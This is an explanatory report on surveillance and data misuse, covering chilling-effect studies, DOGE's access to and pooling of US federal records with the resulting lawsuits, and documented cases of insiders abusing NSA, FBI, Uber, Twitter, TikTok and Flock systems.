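Surveillance has what lawyers call a chilling effect when people avoid lawful acts because someone may be watching. Former residents of Xinjiang described this to Human Rights Watch. Many avoided saying anything substantial, and one man said that people were scared because they didn't know which apps or websites the police considered unlawful. These accounts are believable, but they come from people who had left the region and agreed to an interview, so they can't show how common the behavior was.

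Researchers have measured chilling effects more systematically in democracies, mainly by comparing behavior before and after Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. He found that visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after the revelations, depending on the calculation, and that a rising trend became a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google's data on search volumes in several countries. They found that searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell relative to searches for other terms.

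The millions of people in both studies didn't know their behavior would be analyzed, which makes the results more convincing than a survey's. But everyone learned about the surveillance at the same time, so there was no comparison group that hadn't heard about it. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and neither study could track individuals to see who had changed their habits or why. Both studies also measured the effect of *learning* about surveillance, which may fade once people get used to the idea.

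In a 2016 experiment, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes, after reminding a randomly chosen group of them that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made some people less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, particularly if they considered the monitoring justified. Stoycheff measured only what people said they would do.

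The best evidence of lasting effects comes from East Germany. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighboring counties across district borders, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and voted less. This suggests that surveillance can change behavior long after it ends. But an informer might be a friend or a colleague, so human spying may damage trust between people in a way that cameras don't.

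None of these studies tested AI surveillance, and the Chinese data on protest can't make up for this because they don't separate the effects of fear from those of arrests. A direct test would count how many people attend meetings, clinics or places of worship in similar neighborhoods before and after the police install facial recognition.

### What makes a system easy to misuse

Sania and colleagues compared six systems: the Xinjiang platform, Flock's cameras, British police vans with facial recognition, Moscow's metro payment system, Israel's Lavender system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, and a tool that Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. They traced each system from its conception to its current state, looking for features that make repression easier. Their evidence came mainly from documents they examined in July and August 2025. They found many of these features in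 both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected the two to differ.

Authorities can expand surveillance by joining records that different bodies collected for different purposes, or by reusing a system built for something harmless. Moscow, for example, introduced Sfera as a convenience that lets metro passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used its existing cameras and database to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported arrests shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet happened.

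Vague criteria make misuse easier. The Xinjiang platform could flag people for using too much electricity, and Lavender reportedly treated frequent changes of phone or address as suspicious, although people often change phones and move during a war. When almost anyone can meet the criteria, officials can pursue whomever they choose and attribute the decision to the software.

Human review doesn't help much if nobody enforces it. The Israeli military said analysts checked each of Lavender's targets, but investigative reporters found that some analysts spent about 20 seconds on a target and confirmed only that the person was male. Flock's vague search logs have the same weakness, since the people these safeguards were meant to restrain could decide how seriously to take them.

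Amsterdam, by contrast, tested its welfare tool with outside evaluators, gave them access to the model and its data, and disclosed the results. The tool wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens and people with non-Western nationalities more often than others. The city shut it down after a series of bias audits, making it the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. The bias was an unintended flaw, but the same kind of access to a model and its data would help auditors notice if an official had changed the criteria to target critics.

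The comparison has serious limits. The researchers chose systems that already raised concern and had enough public information in English. They looked for features that help repression and left those that restrain it for later research, so they can't say how well courts, elections or a free press make up for a risky design. They also set aside enormous differences in scale and harm. China detained up to a million people in Xinjiang, and nothing comparable has happened with Flock. Shared features therefore don't show that the systems are equally dangerous.

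Sania and colleagues have better support for their argument that repression doesn't require advanced AI. In Xinjiang, if-then rules were enough because the government could combine the records, send officers to every door and detain people without trial.

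## One government's attempt to pool its records: DOGE and US federal data

The authorities in Xinjiang could combine police, travel and household records because they controlled all of them. In the United States, personal records are spread across federal agencies. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tax returns, the Social Security Administration (SSA) has earnings histories, the health department has medical claims, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has immigration files. Some of this separation comes from old software, but Congress created some of it deliberately after Watergate, through laws based on purpose limitation, the rule that whoever collects data for one purpose may not use it for an unrelated one.

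Officials have tried to get around this separation before, as Brookings recounts in *Privacy under siege* (2025). After the September 11 attacks in 2001, a Pentagon research agency planned to search travel, medical, financial and other records for patterns that might precede terrorism. Congress ended funding for the program, called Total Information Awareness, in 2003 after a public outcry. The attempt that began in 2025 had a much vaguer purpose and got much further.

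### How DOGE got access

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize government technology. Despite its name, DOGE was not a cabinet department. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, led it in practice for less than six months. DOGE sent small teams into agencies to ask for access to their systems.

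According to Brookings, DOGE sought access to the Treasury's payment system, which contains Social Security numbers, home addresses and tax returns. It also sought data from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, which holds federal employees' background checks, bank details and medical information. Brookings also lists systems at the Social Security Administration and at the education, labor and health departments.

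Career officials at the Social Security Administration resisted when DOGE staff asked for "unprecedented" access to records with people's names attached, according to an appeals court opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026). The officials resigned after a standoff, and their refusal delayed access only until a new acting administrator granted it.

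The team at SSA had about ten members, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026), an NPR report. One of them, the engineer Aram Moghaddassi, worked for DHS at the same time. In March 2025 he asked for access to an immigration database to look up the status of noncitizens with Social Security numbers. Later that week he used his DHS account to ask the Florida governor's office for the state's voting data. A whistleblower told Congress that DOGE engineers carried backpacks full of laptops, each with access to a different agency's systems. People with access to several agencies' systems can link records without building a central database.

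### The order against silos

On March 20, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" by sharing unclassified records with one another as far as the law allowed. The order also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money. The Washington Post then reported that DOGE wanted to create a single central database. A White House spokesman confirmed to the Atlantic that DOGE was combining data from different agencies, but did not answer questions about which data it had or how it would protect that data.

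There is no public evidence that anyone finished a database holding everything. The clearest result is a new version of SAVE, a DHS system that officials had used to check the immigration status of people born abroad. The administration linked it to Social Security records. By August 2025, an official could check whether someone was a citizen by entering their name, birth date and the last four digits of their Social Security number. DHS has encouraged states to use SAVE to check their voter rolls, and by January 2026 it was adding driver's license information to the system. NPR found cases where SAVE wrongly flagged citizens.

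### Tax and health records for deportation

The sharing of tax records went furthest in the summer of 2025. The IRS had agreed in April to help ICE find people, and the acting IRS commissioner left soon afterward. In July, the IRS began processing ICE's requests for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records, about 4 percent of that number, by the time a judge stopped the program.

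A federal appeals court ruled on September 8, 2026, that the IRS had illegally shared taxpayer information with immigration authorities (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The law required ICE to supply a taxpayer's address before the IRS could release anything. The IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that this "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". An employee who had to approve each request might have noticed that the address was missing, but the IRS had replaced that employee with a very simple automated check that didn't require AI.

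The government also shared health records. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported on an agreement to give ICE access to personal data on 79 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A federal judge in California blocked the data sharing for the states that had sued. In December he allowed ICE to receive basic details such as addresses, but not medical records.

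### What linked records reveal

Suppose that Ana Reyes, an invented woman, is a US citizen who works in a laundry in Tulsa. Four agencies have records about her family:

| Records | What they contain |
|---|---|
| Tax | Her current address, her wages, one child, and a husband, Luis, who has no Social Security number |
| Social Security | Her place of birth, her citizenship, her parents' names and every employer she has had |
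| Health | Her son's kidney treatment every Thursday morning, and her own prescription for an antidepressant |
| Immigration | Luis's photograph, his fingerprints, a visa that expired in 2016 and an address he left years ago |

An immigration officer with only the last file knows that Luis overstayed his visa but not where he is. The tax return gives his home address, and the health claims suggest that he or Ana will be at a particular clinic on Thursday mornings. Her parents' names may lead to another house where he could be staying.

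The linked records are just as useful to someone who wants to hurt Ana. If she criticizes an official who can see them, that official can learn that her husband could be deported, her son depends on a public program, and she has been treated for depression, even though no single agency's file contains all of this.

Most of these files include a Social Security number or can be matched to one that does, so a single database command can join them. AI becomes useful for text that doesn't fit into a table. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs holds notes from therapy sessions, and a language model could search them for anything embarrassing.

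Without a shared number, linking records is much less reliable. Public voter lists usually leave out Social Security numbers, so anyone comparing them with federal records has to rely on names and birth dates, which different people can share. If a state checked 8 million voters and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would question the citizenship of 8,000 people. The records can also be out of date. If Luis moved out last year, the officers at the door would find only Ana and her son.

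### Reading and editing

An official with permission to read a record can search it and usually copy it, while one with permission to edit can change facts that other people and computers rely on. For example, an official who can only read Ana's records might learn that she takes an antidepressant, but one who can edit them could mark her as dead. Her bank, her employer and her son's health insurer might all act on that entry before she found out.

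In 2025, Treasury officials said that DOGE could only read the payment system, but later told a court that they had briefly given one DOGE employee permission to edit part of it by mistake. They found no sign that he had changed anything.

In April 2025 the New York Times reported, based on documents and anonymous sources, that SSA had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its list of dead people to pressure them to leave the country. Banks, employers and other agencies use this list, so people on it can lose access to their accounts and benefits. The White House said those immigrants had criminal records or links to terrorism. *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE's SSA moves after 'inadequate responses'* (Bracken, 2026) reports that a whistleblower alleged in June 2026 that DOGE had planned to add 2.7 million people to the same list to trigger immigration enforcement. Nobody has shown that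 officials carried out this larger plan, but the reported addition of the 6,000 immigrants supports the worry that officials could penalize people just by changing a database entry.

Read-only access is still a serious risk because someone who copies a database can do anything with the copy. Changes to the copy don't affect the official record, but the agency may not be able to see who searches the copy.

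### What is known about AI

Most of the linking described so far needs no AI. The reports that DOGE used AI on personal data or staff messages come mainly from people whom journalists did not name:

- In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that DOGE had fed sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending cuts. The data included personal details of people who managed grants.
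- Later that month, NBC News reported a plan to have a language model read federal workers' replies to an email asking what they had done the previous week. The model would help decide whether their jobs were necessary.
- In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, which didn't settle whether anyone was monitoring messages.
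- In May 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE was using a customized version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to analyze government data. DHS denied that DOGE had pushed its employees to use any particular tool.

The best-documented tool is one that DOGE used to pick contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs to cancel. ProPublica examined the tool in June 2025 after obtaining its code, and the programmer who wrote it spoke on the record. The tool read only the beginning of each contract and sometimes greatly overstated the contract's value. But it analyzed contracts with companies, so it isn't evidence that DOGE used AI to profile individuals.

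The report about hostile messages is the most relevant to concentrated control, because someone who can easily find disloyal employees can remove them before they refuse an order. That report is also one of the hardest to confirm, because only people inside the agency would know whether it is true. None of these reports showed that anyone lost a job because of what an AI system had found.

### Could the data give an AI company extraordinary power?

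Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, worried about a different use of the data. She argued in *DOGE threat* that xAI could gain an enormous advantage by training its models on federal records.

Stanger argues that federal records are unusual because they show what people did and what happened next, often over decades, and include people who never go online. AI companies have trained their models mostly on internet text, in which people write what they think or what they want others to believe. A model trained on this text can repeat opinions about a health policy, but Stanger thinks one trained on Medicare records could learn which treatments worked for which patients. She also thinks a model trained on Treasury data could forecast the economy better than anyone else.

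Governments, insurers and investors might come to depend on one company's predictions if it alone had these records. Cities might let it run services they no longer understood well enough to run themselves. Stanger argues that removing names would not solve the problem, because the company could still learn how to influence whole populations, including their votes. She accepts that some of the same abilities could be useful if accountable public agencies controlled them.

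Stanger's evidence that the data might reach xAI is that some DOGE staff also worked for Musk's companies. Employees of SpaceX, his rocket company, had email addresses at the Federal Aviation Administration. The White House press secretary said that DOGE's data were not being used to train Musk's models. Stanger also notes that Grok's answers did not clearly rule out such training, but this is almost no evidence, because chatbots' answers about their own training data are usually unreliable.

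No public evidence shows that xAI received the records or trained on them, but outsiders can't verify the White House's denial. The dual employment was a real conflict of interest. Stanger's argument that the data is valuable is stronger than the argument about how a company would use it. Tables of payments and claims may be better suited to ordinary statistical methods than to training a chatbot. Economists have used tax records for years, under strict rules, to study how children's neighborhoods affect their later income. Their work has influenced policy, but it hasn't given them control over anyone. A company that could use the records in secret would be more dangerous, mainly because nobody could check its conclusions or stop it from looking up individuals.

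She also overstates how accurate the records are. SSA's inspector general reported in 2023 that the agency's main file of Social Security numbers listed about 19 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no date of death, though almost all of them must be dead.

### Does linking records catch fraud?

Musk defended the project by saying that the government's biggest weakness against fraud was that its databases "don't talk to each other". In principle he has a point, because an agency that pays pensions but can't see death records will go on paying people who have died. Shortly before Trump took office, the Treasury announced that access to SSA's full list of deaths had helped it prevent or recover $31 million in payments to dead people in five months. Congress had approved that access for a limited period and purpose.

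The possible savings are much larger than that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted about $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 budget year. Only part of that total was fraud. Many of the payments were mistakes or lacked proper paperwork, so linking records could prevent only some of them.

DOGE has shown much less fraud than Musk suggested. In February 2025 he said that huge numbers of impossibly old people might be collecting Social Security. The records he was looking at lacked death dates, a problem the inspector general had already reported. They covered 19 million people, 98 percent of whom were receiving no payments. According to Brookings, new checks on benefit claims made by phone flagged two out of 110,000 as probably fraudulent. The checks also slowed retirement claim processing by 25 percent.

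DOGE's search for illegal voters produced a similar result. Antonio Gracias, an investor who worked with DOGE at SSA, said in the spring of 2025 that his team had found thousands of noncitizens on the voter rolls in a handful of states. By the end of April, he had told reporters that DOGE had referred 57 cases for prosecution and that the people involved "may or may not have voted".

DOGE's website eventually claimed more than $200 billion in savings. The total combined canceled contracts, job cuts and many other measures, with no separate figure for linking records, and journalists found large errors in it. A newspaper report reposted by the Office of Rep. John B. Larson as *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026) concluded that DOGE had found no widespread fraud in Social Security's retirement and disability programs.

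Linking records might still work if competent people did it. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025), Leland Dudek, SSA's acting chief at the time, described the DOGE team as people "who didn't know what they were doing". But fraud investigators usually begin with anonymous data and ask for names when something looks wrong. The Treasury's success with death records came from one narrow comparison, and it is hard to see why ten people needed nearly everything SSA held on everyone.

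### The Social Security case

Two unions and a retirees' advocacy group sued SSA in February 2025. On March 20, the day of Trump's order against silos, Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander in Maryland temporarily blocked DOGE's access to personal data at the agency. She compared giving DOGE so much data to "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer". In April she extended the block while the case continued, and an appeals court voted 9–6 to leave it in place.

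On June 6 the Supreme Court lifted the block, with three justices dissenting. Under the order, quoted in NTD's *Supreme Court Allows DOGE Access to Social Security Records*, SSA could give its DOGE team access to the records "in order for those members to do their work". The court allowed this while the lower courts decided whether the access was legal, which they were still doing more than a year later. For the people in the records, this temporary decision mattered at least as much as a final one, because nobody can make officials forget what they have already read or copied.

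Four days later, a former DOGE employee at SSA asked for Numident, the agency's main file of Social Security numbers, to be copied to a private cloud, according to Michigan Public (2025). The file covers more than 300 million people and includes their birth dates, citizenship and parents' names. SSA's chief data officer, Charles Borges, filed a whistleblower complaint in August. He said DOGE had created a live copy without the required security controls and that SSA couldn't track who was using it. He resigned soon afterward, saying the agency had forced him out. SSA replied that the data were in a secure environment walled off from the internet and that it knew of no breach.

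### What the government later admitted

In January 2026 the government had to correct what it had told the court. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent the appeals court a copy of the Justice Department's "Notice of Corrections to the Record". It contains several admissions:

- On March 24, 2025, four days after the judge's order, a DOGE team member was still searching Numident. SSA ended the team's access around noon that day.
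- Earlier that month, a team member had emailed DHS an encrypted file, with copies to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE employee at the Labor Department. SSA believes it held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but can't open it to check.
- For ten days in March, the team shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that SSA had not approved. The agency doesn't know what they shared or whether it is still there.
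- A team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. SSA said it had learned of the agreement only in November 2025.

These admissions are strong evidence because they come from the side with the most reason to play them down. But they don't go as far as some news reports, which said that DOGE staff had tried to give the political group Social Security data. The notice says that emails suggest the group could have asked the staff to match the data with voter rolls, and that SSA had seen no evidence that the staff shared any. It doesn't discuss the copy of Numident that Borges complained about, so it supports his account of careless practices without confirming his main allegation.

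SSA had told the court that it tracked all access to its systems, but the admissions also show that it took months to discover what a team of about ten people had done and still couldn't reconstruct all of it. Audits provide little protection if the people being audited can move data where auditors can't see it.

SSA referred two team members to the office that investigates illegal political activity by federal employees. An anonymous Justice Department official told the Washington Post that the department was not investigating DOGE.

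In March, an anonymous whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had told colleagues he had two Social Security databases, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and planned to share the data with his new employer. SSA said the engineer and the company had both denied it, according to the Office of Rep. John B. Larson's *New Social Security whistleblower alleges DOGE worker improperly accessed data* (2026). The agency's inspector general opened an investigation. The claim is plausible given what SSA has admitted about the team, but for now it depends on one person's account of what someone else said.

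### Where the lawsuits stand

On April 10, 2026, the full appeals court threw out Hollander's block on DOGE's access. The judges accepted that giving unauthorized people access to someone's records is a real injury even if nobody misuses the records, much like going through a stranger's wallet. But they thought the plaintiffs might still get money or a permanent order at the end of the case, so the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of harm that justifies an emergency block. Six judges disagreed with this part of the ruling. One of them, Robert King, wrote that the corrected record showed that DOGE's staff were "rogue actors".

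The case then went back to Hollander, who allowed the plaintiffs to demand documents and testimony. In its *Motion to Rescind or Stay Court’s April 14 Order as Improvidently Granted* (2026), the Social Security Administration argued that nothing was left to decide because it no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander rejected the motion on June 26.

The plaintiffs in the case against OPM have had more success. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled that the agency had broken the law by opening millions of personnel records to DOGE. The government had said it needed the access to modernize its technology, but she found nothing in the record to support this. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, notes that OPM has since withdrawn the access and that many DOGE staff have left the government. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier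 Foundation, a digital rights group on the plaintiffs' side. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy, and the government argues that none is needed, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026).

Other courts have been less sympathetic to such claims. In a separate case brought by unions and veterans, an appeals panel threw out another order blocking DOGE's access, and the full court declined to rehear the case in the spring of 2026, as Mealey's reports in *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied* (2026). These outcomes conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals courts were deciding whether to stop the access before trial, while Cote was deciding whether it had been legal.

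The block on sharing tax addresses with ICE remains in force after the September ruling. In October, judges in another appeals court also sounded doubtful about the practice. They suggested that the government's reading of an exception for criminal investigations could let it target almost anyone's tax return, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

### Where the data are

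DOGE had ended by late July 2026, but some of its people stayed in government. Several moved into permanent jobs at SSA, and Moghaddassi became one of the agency's two chief information officers, though by January 2026 his name was no longer on an official list. The links DOGE helped build between agencies can also continue without it.

Finding out what happened to the data is still difficult. Two senators complained in July 2026 that for more than a year SSA had given them answers that were unresponsive or later turned out to be false. On October 13 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over a watchdog group's request for DOGE's records (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE*). A month later another group, American Oversight, sued SSA for emails and texts that mention thumb drives, "god-level" access and the list of dead people. *SSA sued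 by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had not given the group any documents.

The plaintiffs in the OPM case want the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Such an order would be hard to enforce without knowing what the staff copied, and SSA doesn't know what DOGE staff copied there.

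## Cases of abuse by insiders and owners

Some organizations have kept better records than the Social Security Administration of how their own people misused personal data. Most of those people had far less power than a president or the owner of a platform, and few needed advanced AI, but investigators know what they did and how it was discovered. By contrast, when an owner changes what a chatbot or a feed shows people, anyone can look at the result, but few can find out who ordered the change.

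### Spouses and girlfriends at the NSA

In August 2013, soon after Snowden's revelations, Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA about staff who had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied that it had confirmed 12 cases since the start of 2003. In eight of them, the employee had looked up a spouse or a current or former partner.

One NSA employee found a foreign number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and had the agency's system collect calls on that number, including her husband's. Another employee said she routinely entered the phone numbers of foreigners she met socially to make sure they weren't "shady characters". On his first day with access, a member of the military ran searches on six email addresses belonging to his ex-girlfriend.

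| How the abuse came out | Cases |
|---|---|
| The employee confessed or took a polygraph test | 5 |
| Someone reviewed the search logs | 4 |
| A woman told a colleague she suspected the employee was listening to her calls | 1 |
| Internal discovery, method not stated | 2 |

One log review exposed the searches for the ex-girlfriend's email addresses within four days. But the man whose lover grew suspicious had been listening to women's calls for about five years, and another man looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 and admitted it only in 2011, before a routine polygraph. Most private employers in the United States can't require staff to take polygraphs, so they would probably have missed some of these cases.

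The punishments were mild. Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them, and the other two received reprimands, one with a ten-day suspension. Two of the three military members lost rank and pay, and the third lost access to the database. The letter mentions several referrals to the Justice Department but no prosecutions.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

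The FBI's improper searches were far more numerous, but it is less clear that anyone meant harm. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. This also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff can search the collected messages for an American's name, but are supposed to do so only if they have specific reasons to expect foreign intelligence.

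A court opinion unsealed in May 2023 showed that the FBI had misused the Section 702 database 278,000 times (McBrien, 2023, *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse*). Staff had searched for crime victims, people arrested at the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was "a target of foreign influence", according to the opinion (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

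The most detailed account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). It attributes many of the violations to badly designed software and to staff who misunderstood the rules. Until 2021, an FBI search included the Section 702 data unless the user opted out, so some employees searched that data without realizing it. They could also search thousands of names at once with a single justification. A search on 19,000 donors is alarming whatever the reason, but there is no public evidence that the analyst wanted to help or hurt a politician.

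Justice Department lawyers found most of these problems by reviewing records of the searches. After the surveillance court complained, the FBI stopped including the data in searches by default, required a lawyer's approval for large batches of them and introduced penalties for repeated violations. Recorded searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. (One large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure.) Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports a rise to 7,413 the following year.

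These figures count only what the system recorded. In August 2024 the lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff identify people who had been in contact with a surveillance target and read their messages. The software did not classify this as a search, so it recorded no reason, required no approval and left nothing to audit. The lawyers had no direct access to the system and could only watch FBI employees use it. They thought most uses of the filter would probably have met the standard for a search, but they had no past records to check. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and later restored it with logging.

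Sources disagree about how much this matters. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for searches that the FBI had identified as concerning Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a federal privacy board report that puts compliance at 98.5 percent and raises the concern that agents may now be avoiding proper searches. *FISA Section 702* (2026), from the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, argues that nobody can know the real rate if some searches went uncounted. It also cites newspaper reports that a classified court opinion from March 2026 found that the FBI was using a similar filter and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too.

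The Brennan Center is right that the percentages can't cover unrecorded searches, though this doesn't show that those searches were worse. The court opinion might settle some of this, but Laperruque (2026) complains in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the government was still withholding it in late October. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, though surveillance under the court's March authorization can continue for up to a year after that order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

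### Uber, Twitter and TikTok

Uber had a tool called "God View" that showed the live location of its cars and passengers. In 2014 Josh Mohrer, who ran Uber in New York, used it to track the BuzzFeed reporter Johana Bhuiyan as she travelled to meet him. HuffPost's *Uber Settles Investigation Into Creepy 'God View' Tracking Program* reports that he was waiting for her when she got out of the car. He told her he had been tracking her. She published the story, and Uber disciplined him.

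New York's attorney general investigated Uber for 14 months, according to Fortune (2016). CBS News' *Uber agrees to settlement in "God View" privacy case* reports that the settlement required Uber to encrypt riders' locations. Uber also paid a $20,000 penalty for reporting an unrelated data breach too late.

Uber promised to monitor its staff's access more closely. In a 2017 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had soon let this monitoring lapse. For about six months, the commission said, Uber monitored access only to the accounts of certain prominent insiders, such as its own executives.

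The harm to free speech was more obvious in the Twitter case. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. In December 2014 an aide to a Saudi royal gave him a luxury watch, which he later valued at $42,000, and he began looking up private information about critics of Saudi Arabia. He also received two payments of $100,000. The Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison* reports that a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and several other crimes.

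The engineer Ali Alzabarah allegedly took much more. Middle East Eye reports that prosecutors accused him of accessing thousands of accounts. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* says that Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter's managers confronted him. He has never stood trial. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter had acted on a warning from Western intelligence officials, so its own monitoring apparently didn't catch him.

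In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's convictions, for giving the FBI a false invoice. It ruled that prosecutors should not have brought the charge in California, because he had made the invoice at his home in Seattle (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026)). The ruling did not concern what he had done with users' data.

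It is hard to prove how a data leak affected the people whose data was exposed. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker in Riyadh, mocked the Saudi government from an anonymous Twitter account. Security officers took him from his office in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He has sued Twitter, but how the government linked him to the account is "a mystery" (Fortune, 2023). It could plausibly have identified him through a leak from inside Twitter, an informer or a hacked phone.

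In 2022, members of the internal audit team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that then controlled TikTok, tried to find out who was leaking to the press. They looked up the IP addresses of several journalists who used TikTok to see whether the journalists had been near ByteDance employees, but they didn't find the leaker. Forbes reported in October that the team planned to track Americans, and ByteDance denied it. In December, after an investigation by an outside law firm, the company admitted that staff had obtained the journalists' data and said it had fired four people.

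### Police officers and license plates

Police officers can search Flock's network of license plate cameras without a warrant. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. One Wisconsin officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

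The case of Michael Steffman is the closest to concentrated control. He became police chief of Braselton, Georgia, in 2025 after 20 years in its police force. He looked up the cars of his ex-girlfriend Marci Bakely and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He texted Bakely about where she had been, and in July 2024 he admitted using a "Flock camera" but said it was a single lapse. She learned the truth months later from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects police search logs released under public records laws. Lookout Santa Cruz (2025) reports that local activists used Braselton's logs to show that he had also searched the cameras of Capitola, California, about 2,000 miles away.

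Bakely asked a judge for a restraining order in August 2025. The judge refused, saying she had no evidence of current stalking. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Bakely asked the Post. She complained to the sheriff's office, which passed the case to state investigators, who arrested Steffman that November. The charges included stalking and misuse of the plate readers (AP, *Georgia police chief charged with using license plate readers to stalk*, 2025). Steffman died in April 2026, before trial, and officials called it a suicide.

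Flock's search logs have helped to convict people, and the company says they prove that its safeguards work. But the logs did not stop Steffman, and they reveal abuse only if someone reads them. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* keeps a running list of cases and found that most came to light only after victims went to the police, and only a few through internal investigations. The Institute is suing cities over the cameras, so it has an interest in the dispute. But its list also credits at least six cases to audits and includes at least five that began with reporters, some of whom had spotted odd patterns in public logs.

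Audits can catch abuse when departments do them. Police in Mooresville, North Carolina, found during an audit of their Flock system that an officer had allegedly looked up her boyfriend's ex-wife (Shapiro, 2026, *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras*). In April 2026 Flock introduced a feature that automatically looks for suspicious searches, such as repeated lookups of one car. A department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after using it. But the feature is optional, and only about a quarter of agencies had turned it on by August.

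Other departments give auditors little information. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that officers there had justified 85 percent of searches with one word, such as "suspicious". In Indianapolis, an officer told investigators he had used a colleague's login to search for his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged a detective with misusing Flock. The detective had previously investigated another officer's misuse of it.

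A police chief can also get others to do the searching. The Institute for Justice lists a case in Creve Coeur, Illinois, where the chief allegedly told his officers to track his ex-wife. Both he and his deputy resigned.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

David Ulevitch, whose firm has invested in Flock, told the Post that the known cases were "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of police officers in the country. Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that by late September the Post had counted at least 100 police employees in such cases. That is roughly one in 1,400 of Flock's active users, who number about 140,000. This figure assumes that everyone who misused the cameras has been caught.

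The number of known cases depends on how many people abuse a system and how likely each is to be found out. The NSA's 12 cases could mean about 24 abusers if each had a one in two chance of being found out, or about 240 if the chance was one in 20. The inspector general's letter contains no information on which estimate is closer.

The count also depends on how hard people look for misuse. The Post's figure doubled between August and late September, probably because of more searching and publicity rather than a sudden jump in misuse. The Indianapolis police had no regular audits until recently. After the Post's reporting, the department suspended one officer and audited its whole system, and by the end of September prosecutors had charged five.

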